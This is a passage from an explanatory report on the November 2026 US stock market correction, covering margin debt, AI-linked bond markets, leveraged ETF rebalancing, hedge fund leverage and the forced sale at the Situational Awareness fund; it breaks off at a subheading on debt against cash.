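# Margin debt and AI bonds as warning signs in the November 2026 stock market correction

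## The November 2026 warning and the terms it uses

In October and November 2026 the US stock market fell from record highs, and shares in companies that build or supply artificial intelligence (AI) fell most. Two kinds of borrowing drew attention as prices dropped. Investors owed their brokers a near-record sum, secured on the shares in their accounts, and technology companies had sold bonds on an unprecedented scale to pay for data centers. Either kind of borrowing can make a fall in prices worse, and some commentators warned that both might do so at once.

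One such warning appeared in Taiwan on 30 November, when 徐 (2026) reported in *美股2大泡沫恐同步破裂！*, an article for the news site NOWnews, that two large bubbles in US stocks might burst together, because margin borrowing and the market for AI bonds were both showing warning signs. According to the article, the bull market, a long rise in share prices, began in October 2022, and enthusiasm for AI and the building of data centers drove the S&P 500 and Nasdaq indexes, at one point, to double their previous lows.

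The article attributes the warning to "foreign media" and is labeled a compiled report, the term Taiwanese outlets use for stories their staff assemble from other publications. The foreign source has not been identified. It may be one of the pieces that the American investment site Motley Fool ran in August and October 2026 calling margin debt Wall Street's biggest bubble, but nothing links them to NOWnews.

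The argument was not new. On 14 September two Chinese articles presented margin debt as a larger danger than AI: 金融界's *近30年市场崩盘全应验！保证金债务 14 个月狂飙 77%* (2026), on a financial site, and 证券时报's *今夜闪崩暴跌，三重利空围攻“华尔街最大泡沫* (2026), from a securities newspaper. Early in November Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, said that fast-growing leverage in finance and the AI companies' reliance on debt resembled the signals before the 2008 crisis, according to 金融界's *全球金融市场承压* (2026). On 19 November a blog post, Mark's *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (2026), also paired margin debt with AI debt. Several of these pieces repeat one another's figures, so the number of pieces adds little support to the argument.

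### How far prices fell

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies that gives the largest the most weight, was still setting records in the week of 9 October, according to 许's *五大信号警示市场隐患！AI泡沫与美债危机或同步逼近*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis. That same week, the price of insurance against default by Meta, Google, Microsoft and above all Oracle was rising. Over October, the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, lost more than $2 trillion in value, according to 金融界. Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described another sharp fall in data-center shares on 5 November.

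The decline was steepest in the middle of the month. On Thursday 19 November the S&P 500 fell 2%, its sixth loss in a row, and closed 8.2% below its October record. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), using Associated Press figures, also reports that more than 90% of the shares in the index fell that day. The losses came even though investors strongly welcomed the stock market debut of Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

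The next day was worse, though many accounts of the fall stop at that 8.2%. Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 dropped a further 3.7%. The Nasdaq composite, which covers nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, lost all its gains for the year.

| Date of close | S&P 500 | Distance below the October record |
|---|---|---|
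| October record | about 7,817 | |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3.3% |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | 8.2% |
| 20 November | about 6,910 | 11.6% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 6.6% |
| 3 December | 7,405.98 | 5.3% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.6% |

Some of these levels are calculated from the agencies' reports. The close of 7,175.83 was 8.2% below the record, so the record was about 7,817 (7,175.83 ÷ 0.918). The level for 20 November is calculated from the 3.7% loss, and those for 13 November and 3 December from published changes in points.

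A correction is conventionally a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. The S&P 500 entered one on 20 November, when it fell below about 7,035. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, did so the same day. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), citing the news agency UPI, reported that the Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20% below its high, the usual threshold for a bear market. That was a reading from the middle of a trading day for one technology-heavy index, so it does not mean that "the Nasdaq" or the whole market was in a bear market. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 14% in the same session.

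The S&P 500 itself never came near a bear market on these figures. It would have had to close below about 6,254, another 9.5% down from its level on 20 November. If a bull market ends only with a 20% fall, the one that began in October 2022 had not ended.

Even on 20 November the selling was uneven. Technology shares fell 7.3%, while consumer staples, the makers and sellers of food and household goods, rose 0.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower* (2026). (Its headline describes staples as lagging, which its own figures contradict.) Investors tend to treat staples companies as a shelter because households buy their goods in good times and bad. A similar shift had begun in October. 凤凰网's *美股回高点受阻* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the equal-weighted S&P 500, in which every company counts the same, was beating the ordinary index by one of the widest monthly margins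 since 1990, which means the typical large company was doing better than the giants.

This pattern looks more like investors pulling out of AI than out of shares in general, but one day's sector figures are weak evidence, and almost everything fell on 19 November. Prices also show only where buyers were keener, not how much money moved. The AI companies are so large that investors selling their shares alone is enough to pull the whole index down.

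Stock prices had already begun to recover when NOWnews published its article. The article appeared at 7:47 on Monday morning in Taipei, which was Sunday evening in New York, so the last trading day before it was Friday 27 November. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% that Friday, bringing its gain since the close of 20 November to about 5.6% and completing what Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, called the market's strongest week in more than a year. Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008.

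The recovery then stalled. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and ended the week 1.27 points from where it had started. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked the drop to reports that OpenAI was nearly 20% below its internal revenue target, and to trouble at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just faced hostile questions in the Senate. Technology shares fell more than 3.8%, but five of the index's eleven sectors did not fall. Oracle fell to its lowest price in over three years. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reported that the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%.

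In early December, the S&P 500 was 6.6% below its record and 6.6% above its level at the start of the year. Commentators differ on when a correction ends, so it is safer to quote the distance from the record than to say whether the index was still in a correction.

### Margin debt, bonds and the companies that issue them

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from their brokers against the securities in their accounts. They pay interest on it and mostly use it to buy more shares than their own cash would allow, which enlarges both gains and losses. FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, publishes the total every month. The record is $1.502 trillion, set in June 2026. 证券时报 describes the total as a rough gauge of investors' appetite for risk, but notes that it normally grows with the market's value, so a new record is not alarming in itself.

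The second red light concerns bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises fixed interest payments and the return of the face value on a set date. Because the payments are fixed, a bond's yield (the annual return to someone who buys at today's price) rises when its price falls. 虎嗅网's *AI债券发行飙升至3350亿美元创纪录* (2026) reports that in the summer a 30-year bond from SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, fell from 99 to 94 cents on the dollar within 15 days of its sale. If such a bond paid $6 a year on a face value of $100, it would yield about 6.07% at a price of $99 and about 6.46% at $94. The early buyer has lost 5% on paper, and SpaceX would have to offer roughly the higher rate on its next bond.

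A company's bond yield can rise because government bond yields have risen, even if investors trust the company as much as before. Analysts therefore look at the credit spread, which is the yield on a company's bond minus the yield on a government bond of similar maturity. On 4 December the ten-year US Treasury yield was 5.02%, so a ten-year company bond yielding 6.5% would have had a spread of 1.48 percentage points. If both yields then rose by half a percentage point, the company would pay more to borrow but its spread would not change.

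News reports also quote another gap that is easy to confuse with the credit spread. 虎嗅网 reported that bonds of the five largest cloud companies yielded 0.6 percentage points more than bonds of other companies with similar ratings. This gap compares corporate bonds with each other rather than with government bonds. Because the ratings are similar, it suggests that investors wanted a higher yield for holding AI debt in particular.

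Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P Global grade the chance that a borrower will fail to pay. They judge investment-grade bonds relatively safe, and many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold little else. High-yield bonds are riskier and pay higher interest, sometimes much higher. Morgan Stanley figures reported in 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026) show that borrowers raised only $5 billion of risky AI-linked debt in October 2026, all of it through a loan to one company, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, at a yield above 11%.

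The phrase "AI bond market" covers two kinds of borrowers, hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, that build most AI data centers. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. In *美股巨震，是熊市来临还是重新洗牌？* (陶, 2026), the economist Tao Dong argues that bond investors had begun to distinguish between the two. In Tao's account, the hyperscalers were spending more than their businesses generated after costs, but they had strong profits from older lines of business and could bear higher interest. Many neoclouds had raised enough cash to last about a year, but would face difficulty when old debt fell due and they had to replace it at the new, higher rates.

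Tao also explains why bond investors became worried before shareholders did. A shareholder may accept considerable risk for the chance to gain many times over if AI succeeds. A bondholder receives the promised interest at best, and so has good reason to sell early. Bond prices do not always keep worsening until shares fall, however. In late October, the week before Tao wrote, data-center bonds steadied while chip shares plunged.

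### Why "bubble" is a judgement

A bubble usually means a price far above what an asset's future income can justify. That income has to be forecast, so people who agree on the current price and every other published number can still disagree about whether there is a bubble.

Measures of share valuation differed widely in July 2026. 赵 (2026), in *华尔街分析师警告：美股正形成“双重泡沫”*, reported that the S&P 500 stood at 20.5 times the profits that analysts expected over the following year, down from 22.4 a year earlier. By this measure shares had become cheaper, although the index had risen about 20%, so expected profits must have grown by about 31% (1.20 × 22.4 ÷ 20.5). The Shiller ratio, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, was about 41. Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis, analysts at the broker Panmure Liberum, then replaced actual profits with profits at their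 long-run trend and got 67.6, higher than at the peak of any earlier American bubble.

The same shares therefore look fairly ordinary or wildly overpriced, depending on which profit figures one believes. Klement and Reis also used the term "double bubble", but for prices and profits rather than the margin debt and AI bonds of the NOWnews article.

Peter Berezin of BCA Research points out in the same article that banks and homebuilders looked cheap before the 2008 crisis because their profits were unsustainable. However, the strategist Savita Subramanian suggests in Kiplinger's *How to Spot a Bubble in Stocks* that the old averages may be a poor guide because the companies now in the S&P 500 are so different from those of the 1980s and 1990s. Calculation can't settle the question because the answer depends on future profits.

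The word "bubble" fits the two warning signs even less neatly. Margin debt is a sum of loans and has no price that could be too high, so calling it a bubble means that borrowing has grown too fast to last. A bond does have a price, but its buyer can never receive more than the promised payments, so a bubble in bonds means that yields are too low for the risk of default. By that definition, the bubble was already deflating when neocloud yields rose over the autumn.

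Even a sound judgement is of little help with timing. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, but shares went on rising for years, and the dot-com bubble did not burst until March 2000 (*rational exuberance*, 2025). Forecasters in 2026 did no better over a shorter period. In September, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026) reported a forecast by the consultancy Capital Economics that shares would fall by a fifth in 2027. According to 证券时报, Capital Economics expected the S&P 500 to climb first to 8,250 by the end of 2026. On 4 December, the index still needed to rise 13% to get there.

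## How borrowed money forces share sales

An investor who has borrowed against shares may be unable to wait out a fall in prices as an outright owner can, because the loan stays the same size while the shares securing it lose value. If the investor's stake, the value of the shares minus the loan, falls too low, the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities. If the investor doesn't meet the call, the broker sells the shares. This is the simplest kind of forced sale, a sale made to meet a lender's demand or a fund's rules, whatever the seller thinks of the price.

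### From the loan to the margin call

Two US rules limit how much investors can borrow through an ordinary margin loan. When they buy shares, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T requires them to pay at least 50% of the price with their own money, a minimum unchanged since 1974. After the purchase, FINRA's Rule 4210 requires the investor's equity, meaning the value of the shares minus the loan, to stay at or above 25% of the shares' value. Brokers can set a higher maintenance requirement, and many ask for 30% or more.

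The value at which a call comes follows from the definition. Let V be the value of the shares, D the loan and m the maintenance requirement. The investor's equity is V − D, and the broker calls when it falls below m × V. At the threshold V − D = mV, which rearranges to:

V = D / (1 − m)

Suppose an investor buys $10,000 of shares with a $5,000 loan. If the requirement is 25%, the broker makes the margin call when the shares are worth less than $5,000 ÷ 0.75, or $6,667. The table shows how the threshold rises with the requirement, and how much the investor would have to sell if the shares fell to $6,000.

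| Maintenance requirement | Value at which the call comes | Fall from $10,000 | Sale needed at $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6,667 | 33.3% | $2,000 |
| 30% | $7,143 | 28.6% | $2,667 |
| 40% | $8,333 | 16.7% | $3,500 |

At $6,000 the investor has $1,000 of equity left, or 16.7% of the value. The 25% rule requires $1,500. Depositing $500 in cash would cover the shortfall, but an investor without cash has to sell $2,000 of shares, because under a 25% rule each dollar of shortfall requires four dollars of sales. The proceeds repay part of the loan, leaving $4,000 of shares, a $3,000 loan and the same $1,000 of equity, which is now exactly 25%.

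Forced sales tend to come in rounds because each sale brings the account back only to the minimum. If the investor's remaining shares then fell another 10%, to $3,600, the equity would be $600, and the investor would have to sell another $1,200 of shares.

The November correction alone was not large enough to trigger a margin call on a diversified account with half its money borrowed at the October record. Someone who bought $10,000 of an S&P 500 fund at that point, borrowing $5,000, would have held shares worth about $8,840 at the close on 20 November. Equity would still have been 43% of that value, enough to satisfy even a 40% requirement. Accounts that hold mostly AI shares, or that borrow under looser rules, are more exposed.

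### What brings the call nearer

Shares of memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by 30% in July 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). If the whole $10,000 account had been in such shares, it would have dropped to $7,000, with equity of 28.6%, and a broker with a 30% requirement would have made a margin call. If half had been in food companies whose share prices did not change, the account would have been worth $8,500, with equity of 41%.

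Brokers commonly set requirements above the FINRA minimum for accounts that depend on one or two volatile shares. If an investor borrowed half the purchase price, a 40% requirement triggers a margin call after the shares fall 16.7%, compared with 33.3% under the FINRA minimum. Brokers can also raise the requirement on existing loans. An account with $8,000 of shares and a $5,000 loan has 37.5% equity, which meets a 30% requirement. If the broker raises the requirement to 40%, the investor must add $200 in cash or sell $500 of shares, even if prices have not moved that day. Brokers have most reason to raise requirements when prices are swinging widely, so the increase often comes during a fall. Standard margin agreements also let brokers sell a customer's shares without waiting for the customer to respond.

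Larger and more experienced investors can use portfolio margin, which replaces the fixed percentages with an estimate of risk. The broker calculates how much the whole portfolio would lose under a range of price moves, typically up to 15% either way for a single share, and requires enough equity to cover the largest loss. Hedged portfolios need much less equity under this method, and even an unhedged one can carry far more debt than under the fixed percentages. With a 15% requirement, an investor could hold $10,000 of shares against an $8,000 loan, and the broker would make a margin call if the shares' value fell 5.9%, to $9,412.

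The rules changed in 2026, but the thresholds in the table stayed the same. On 4 June, new intraday standards replaced the rules for day traders, which had required customers classed as "pattern day traders" to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. Brokers must now work out whether a customer's equity covered the positions held during the day (FINRA, 2026). A customer who habitually leaves shortfalls unpaid, and has not covered one after five business days, can face a 90-day freeze on new borrowing. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to phase in the system.

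FINRA kept its regular maintenance requirements, and the law firm King & Spalding says the new standards work alongside Regulation T's initial requirement. The change makes it easier for people with small accounts to day trade on borrowed money, but it does not change the share price at which someone who holds shares for months gets a margin call.

### The daily trades of leveraged ETFs

Margin accounts are only one source of forced sales. The Financial Stability Board (2026) is an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In a letter it published in August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that leverage could amplify a future market correction. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), his concerns about shares included leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), hedge funds, and momentum strategies, in which investors buy what has been rising.

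A leveraged ETF aims to deliver a fixed multiple of the daily return on an index or a single share. To keep to that multiple, it has to trade even if no lender makes a demand. For example, a fund that promises twice Nvidia's daily return and holds $100 of investors' money needs $200 of exposure to Nvidia, which it usually gets through contracts with banks. If Nvidia falls 14%, as it did on 20 November, the exposure shrinks to $172 and the investors' money to $72. Twice $72 is $144, so the fund has to cut its exposure by $28 before the next day's trading. The banks can then sell the shares they held to hedge that part of the contracts.

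The general formula comes from the same steps. A fund with net assets A and multiple L starts the day with exposure of L × A. After a return of r, the exposure is LA(1 + r) and the net assets are A(1 + Lr). The fund wants exposure of LA(1 + Lr), and the difference is the trade it must make:

Trade = L(L − 1) × r × A

L(L − 1) is 2 for a fund with a multiple of two and 6 for a fund with a multiple of three. It is also 2 for an inverse fund, which aims to return the opposite of the index and so has an L of −1. Inverse funds therefore also sell when prices fall, although people often assume that their trades cancel out those of funds that bet on a rise.

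The amount these funds must sell depends on the mix of funds. JPMorgan estimated that leveraged and inverse ETFs, when they held $117 billion, had to sell almost $7 billion of shares for each 1% drop in prices (InvestmentNews, *Juiced-up ETFs blamed for market volatility*). That implies an average L(L − 1) of just under 6. In September 2026, *Friday Facts* (Glow, 2026) put the assets of leveraged ETFs worldwide at $230 billion.

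Suppose the relevant funds hold $170 billion, a round sum between those two totals. Suppose also that they all follow the S&P 500 and that no investor adds or withdraws money. A 1% fall in the index would then force sales of $3.4 billion if every fund had a multiple of two, or $10.2 billion if every fund had a multiple of three. The 3.7% fall on 20 November would force sales of $12.6 billion or $37.7 billion. The assumptions about the index and investor flows are both crude. Many of these funds follow technology indexes or single shares, which fell much further than the S&P 500 that day.

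Glow doubts that the funds are large enough to threaten markets, and stresses that they hold a small share of ETF assets. But the size of their trades when they make them is more informative than that share. InvestmentNews compared the trades with stock market turnover of about $600 billion a day, and even $37.7 billion would be about 6% of that. However, the funds rebalance near the close, so their orders arrive within a short period and can move prices more than that percentage suggests.

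New money from investors can reduce or eliminate the sale. In the Nvidia example, if investors put $14 into the fund on the day of the fall, its net assets would be $86 and its target exposure $172, so it would not have to sell anything. *Eric Balchunas Says Dip Buyers Keep Piling Into an Nvidia Fund* (FitzGerald, 2026) reported that small investors were still pouring money into a fund that doubles Nvidia's daily return, though it had lost 47% in a month by 13 November. The researchers Ivan Ivanov and Stephen Lenkey found that such flows considerably reduce the funds' need to trade, according to Melin's *Preliminary Fed Report Says Don't Fear Leveraged ETFs*.

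The protection lasts only while people keep buying. If the same investors took out $10 instead, the fund would have to sell $48 of exposure rather than $28. So the formula gives a reasonable first estimate of the selling pressure on a bad day, but the actual sale could be well below or above it.

### Hedge funds and their prime brokers

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and they face fewer limits on borrowing than most funds. They get much of their credit from prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that lend them cash and securities and settle their trades. A fund can also gain exposure to a share without buying it by signing a swap, under which the bank pays the fund if the share rises and collects from it if the share falls. In either case the fund posts collateral, and the bank asks for more when the position loses value. A large fund may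 use several prime brokers, each of which sees only its own part of the borrowing.

Reports on hedge fund leverage sometimes compare $13 trillion of gross assets with $4 trillion of net assets, the part that belongs to investors. The Federal Reserve's chapter *Leverage in the Financial Sector* supports the first figure, putting hedge funds' total assets at $13.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, up 14.8% in a year. The chapter does not give a matching net total, so the $4 trillion figure is less certain. If that figure is right, the funds held about $3.40 of assets for each dollar of their investors' money.

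Much of the funds' borrowing finances trades in government bonds, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they had borrowed more than $9 trillion to buy shares. In these trades, a fund holds two nearly matching positions and tries to profit from a small difference in price. The ratio leaves out derivatives, which the Fed counts in a separate and larger measure of leverage.

The Fed found that leverage was near its record and that the largest funds used the most. Its November 2026 review, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, again found hedge fund leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013, concentrated in a small number of funds. The danger to share prices depends largely on whether a few heavily indebted funds own the same shares, which average leverage doesn't show. One of these heavily indebted funds ran into trouble in July 2026.

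### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that artificial superintelligence was coming, in June 2024. A month later he launched a hedge fund of the same name, though he had never managed money before (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

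The fund bet on the companies that would supply the AI boom. It had $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner. Quiver's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by the end of May 2026 the fund had gained about 270% for the year after fees and passed $20 billion. Its reported return for the first half of 2026 was 439%.

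Outsiders followed the fund through its quarterly filings with the US securities regulator, but these showed its risks poorly. The filing for the first quarter showed a portfolio of $13.68 billion, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). Of that, $8.46 billion was put options on chip companies. These options gain value when the shares fall, and the filing counted them at the value of the shares they covered, which was far more than the fund would have paid for them. These filings also leave out borrowing. A reader in May could have thought the fund was cautious, with a large hedge against a fall in chip shares.

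Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Aschenbrenner was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital on the fund's main bets, including the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the neocloud CoreWeave. Regulation T would allow an ordinary investor to borrow one dollar for each dollar of their own. A fund with $1 of capital and $3 of debt holds $4 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, its equity drops to $0.60, or 16.7% of their new value. If its lenders required equity of 25%, the fund would have to sell a third of its shares to repay debt.

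The fall in July was much larger than 10%. Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and chip shares had their worst month since 2002. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less once Aschenbrenner had to sell. Banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down and led to further demands. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run in a letter to investors.

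By Wednesday 29 July the fund was also trying to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of its stake in Anthropic, but that deal fell through. After negotiations with the investment firms Citadel and Millennium that ran well past midnight, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel before the market opened on Thursday. Citadel paid more than 10% below their market value, and the fund used the money to repay its lenders. The fund kept its Anthropic stake and ended with about $10 billion and no debt. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter, which Sen and Saini reported for Reuters.

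The published figures are mostly consistent. A gain of 439% followed by July's loss of 67% leaves an investor with 1.78 times the starting amount (5.39 × 0.33), close to the 80% gain for the year that Aschenbrenner gave in the letter. The size of the fund is less clear. News reports put its peak at $45 billion, but a 67% loss from that peak would leave about $15 billion, not $10 billion. Roytburg calls the $45 billion capital, while Son calls it assets, which may include borrowed money. The loss also suggests that the reported leverage did not apply to the whole fund. If every dollar of capital had carried $3 of debt and every holding had fallen 30%, the fund would have lost more than all its capital.

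In *More bubble signs*, the financial journalist Philip Coggan sees the story as part of an old pattern in which borrowed money produces spectacular returns in a boom, the returns attract more money and more debt, and a fire sale follows when the boom falters. Being right about AI in the long run would not have saved the fund. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the forced sale came just before the market recovered.

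Losses at Situational Awareness spread to Jane Street, a large trading firm that had invested in the fund. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Only part of that came from the fund, since Jane Street had also made losing bets on Asian shares. It then cut its risk in other strategies as well, which is how one investor's losses can lead to sales of unrelated assets. But Jane Street had earned more than $40 billion from trading in the year to date, and in August it was able to sell $14.6 billion of its own bonds. Situational Awareness entered the autumn without leverage, so margin calls on its old positions cannot explain the November fall.

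### How far forced sales move prices

The effect of forced sales is hard to measure because they happen when bad news is already pushing prices down. The best evidence comes from China's stock market crash of 2015. *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* (2018), by Jiangze Bian, Zhiguo He, Kelly Shue and Hao Zhou, uses the trading records of individual margin accounts to compare investors who held the same share on the same day but had different amounts of debt. This separates the effect of the debt from the effect of news about the company, which every holder of the share receives.

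Investors sold much more heavily as their accounts approached the limit at which the lender could take control. Shares held in large amounts by accounts near that limit fell further than others, but the extra fall later reversed. A fall that reflected worse prospects for the companies should have lasted. Accounts funded by unregulated lenders held fewer assets than regulated brokerage accounts but contributed more to the crash. They could borrow much more against each yuan of their own money.

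The Chinese results support the idea that borrowed money forces share sales, but the size of the effect can't be applied to the United States in 2026 because many of the Chinese accounts had leverage far above what Regulation T permits. Situational Awareness is a closer match because its leverage was similar and prices rebounded after the sale, but one case is not enough to determine how much of the fall in its shares came from its own selling.

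Forced sales make a fall in prices larger, but the rounds of selling die out unless each one lowers prices by at least as much as the one before. Suppose each 1% drop forces sales that lower prices by another 0.2%. That second drop forces sales that lower prices by another 0.04%, and so on, for a total fall of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25%. If each 1% drop instead led to a further 0.5% drop, the total would be 2%. Nobody knows how large this effect is in the US market, and it would grow as more accounts neared their limits.

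Several things limit forced selling. Many investors borrow less than the maximum, or bought years ago at much lower prices, so a moderate fall does not trigger a margin call. Others meet a call with cash. Buyers also appear when prices drop far enough, as Citadel did in July, and a forced seller who finds one large buyer can avoid selling everything on the open market. Lenders' finances also matter, because a broker short of money may call in loans even from financially sound customers. The Fed found that brokers' leverage in late 2025 was slightly below its median for the past decade.

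US exchanges also halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. At the close on 20 November, the index's fall for the day was well short of 7%. A halt gives investors time to find cash and buyers time to look at prices, but it does not reduce the loans.

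## What the margin debt figures show and how well they have predicted falls

Falling prices can force investors to sell, and how much they have to sell depends first on how much they owe. The warnings about a margin debt bubble are based on FINRA's monthly total, so judging them requires knowing what that total covers and whether its past peaks helped predict falls.

### What FINRA counts, and when

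Each month, brokers must report how much customers owed in their margin accounts on the last business day. FINRA's *Margin Statistics* lists the sum of these debts beside free credit balances, the cash customers have left with their brokers. The total does not separate small investors from hedge funds or show what the money was for. Some investors borrow against their shares to buy a house or pay taxes.

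FINRA's total excludes loans that banks make to wealthy customers against their securities. The statistics site Wealth in America cites a Federal Reserve estimate of about $138 billion for such loans in early 2024. The total also excludes borrowing through swaps and the contracts behind leveraged ETFs, though both can force sales. An investor who replaced a margin loan with a leveraged fund would lower the total without taking less risk.

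The Fed publishes a similar-looking series, *Security Brokers and Dealers; Receivables Due from Customers*, available on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. It shows that customers owed brokers $609.7 billion at the end of 2025, about half of FINRA's $1,225.6 billion. The definitions differ, so a chart that switched between the two series would show a false jump.

Comparisons across many years of FINRA's series also need care, because the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA collected the data separately until January 2010. The financial data site Advisor Perspectives adds the two sets together for the years before that. FINRA also warns that some monthly changes may come from brokers revising how they calculate the balances.

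FINRA generally publishes each month's margin debt total in the third week of the following month. When Mark quoted the October total of $1.448 trillion on 19 November, the S&P 500 was 8.2% below its record. The first total to cover November's losses is due in the third week of December. When NOWnews cited margin debt on 30 November, it was therefore describing accounts a month earlier, before the steepest part of the fall.

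### From $851 billion to $1.5 trillion

FINRA reported margin debt of $850.6 billion in April 2025, after new US tariffs had frightened investors. It rose 77% over the next 14 months to its record. The figures below come from FINRA's table up to July 2026, from *Is the AI Bull Market About to Crash?* (Duprey, 2026) for August, and from Advisor Perspectives for September.

| End of month | Margin debt, $ billion | Change over 12 months |
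|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,183.7 | +45.2% |
| January 2026 | 1,279.0 | +36.5% |
| March 2026 | 1,220.9 | +38.7% |
| May 2026 | 1,415.6 | +53.7% |
| June 2026 | 1,502.1 | +49.0% |
| July 2026 | 1,417.2 | +38.6% |
| August 2026 | about 1,454 | +37% |
| September 2026 | about 1,480 | +31.4% |
| October 2026 | about 1,448 | +22% |

Margin debt in October was 3.6% below its June record. Advisor Perspectives gives no annual comparison for October, citing the 2025 government shutdown. The shutdown interrupted the official inflation data, which prevents an inflation-adjusted comparison, but an unadjusted comparison is still possible because FINRA published a figure for October 2025.

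Margin debt peaked more than three months before the S&P 500 set its October record, and almost five months before the index entered a correction. Annual growth in margin debt had been slowing since May, but much of the slowdown came from comparison with a higher base. Debt jumped 29% between May and October 2025, whereas in 2026 it was only slightly higher in October than in May. If debt had not changed at all after May 2026, annual growth would still have dropped from 54% to about 20% by October.

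Margin debt fell by $84.8 billion in July, the largest monthly drop of the period, almost exactly reversing June's rise. Debt was already climbing again when 金融界 suggested in September that the drop might be the start of a bubble bursting. By the end of that month, debt had regained about three-quarters of the loss.

The drop in margin debt did little visible harm to the market. The S&P 500 was just below its high in late July, according to *Margin Call*, by the research firm Continuum Economics, and it rose 2.2% in August. Even if investors had repaid the whole $84.8 billion by selling shares, the sales would have averaged about $3.9 billion a day over July's 22 trading days, or 0.6% of the roughly $600 billion daily turnover. They didn't need to sell that much because some could pay in cash, and cash balances fell by $18.4 billion that month.

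Chip shares did much worse than the market that month. Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in the same weeks, and its repayments may account for part of the drop in debt, though FINRA's figures would not include any borrowing it did through swaps. The national total is a net figure for all shares, so it can decline only modestly despite heavy forced selling in one industry, especially if other investors are taking out new loans.

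### How the choice of scale changes the reading

The dollar total of margin debt tends to grow with the market, so analysts divide it by another quantity or look at its growth, and they reach very different conclusions. The next table shows figures from *Margin Debt Risk* (2026), an article by the American investment adviser Real Investment Advice that compares May 2026 with three earlier peaks.

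| Measure of margin debt | 2000 | 2007 | 2021 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over 12 months | 78% | 68% | 72% | 53.7% |
| Share of the S&P 500's value | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of US annual output (GDP) | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Debt minus investors' cash | $130bn | $80bn | $510bn | $992bn |
| Distance above its own long-run trend | over 150% | about 70% | modest | a few percent |

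May 2026 was the most extreme of the four by share of GDP and by debt minus cash, but the mildest or close to it by the other measures. Correct figures can therefore make it look either alarming or reassuring.

Margin debt as a share of market value is the easiest figure to misread, because publishers measure the market differently. Continuum Economics put the share at about 1.5% in June, which implies a market worth about $100 trillion. Real Investment Advice's figure of 2.2% for May counts only the S&P 500 and implies about $64 trillion. Margin debt rose by 6% from May to June, but a reader comparing the two percentages might conclude that it had fallen by a third.

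A more serious weakness is that the ratio of margin debt to market value tends to stay low during a boom, because rising share prices increase both the market's value and the amount investors can borrow. In November 2025, Real Investment Advice's *Margin Debt Sets Records* judged on this measure alone that margin debt was not a major concern, since the ratio was well below its average of the previous 15 years. But Axios' *Leveraging up* (2026) reported that margin debt minus investors' cash exceeded 1.25% of the market's value at the end of April, near the highest level since 1997.

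#### Debt against cash

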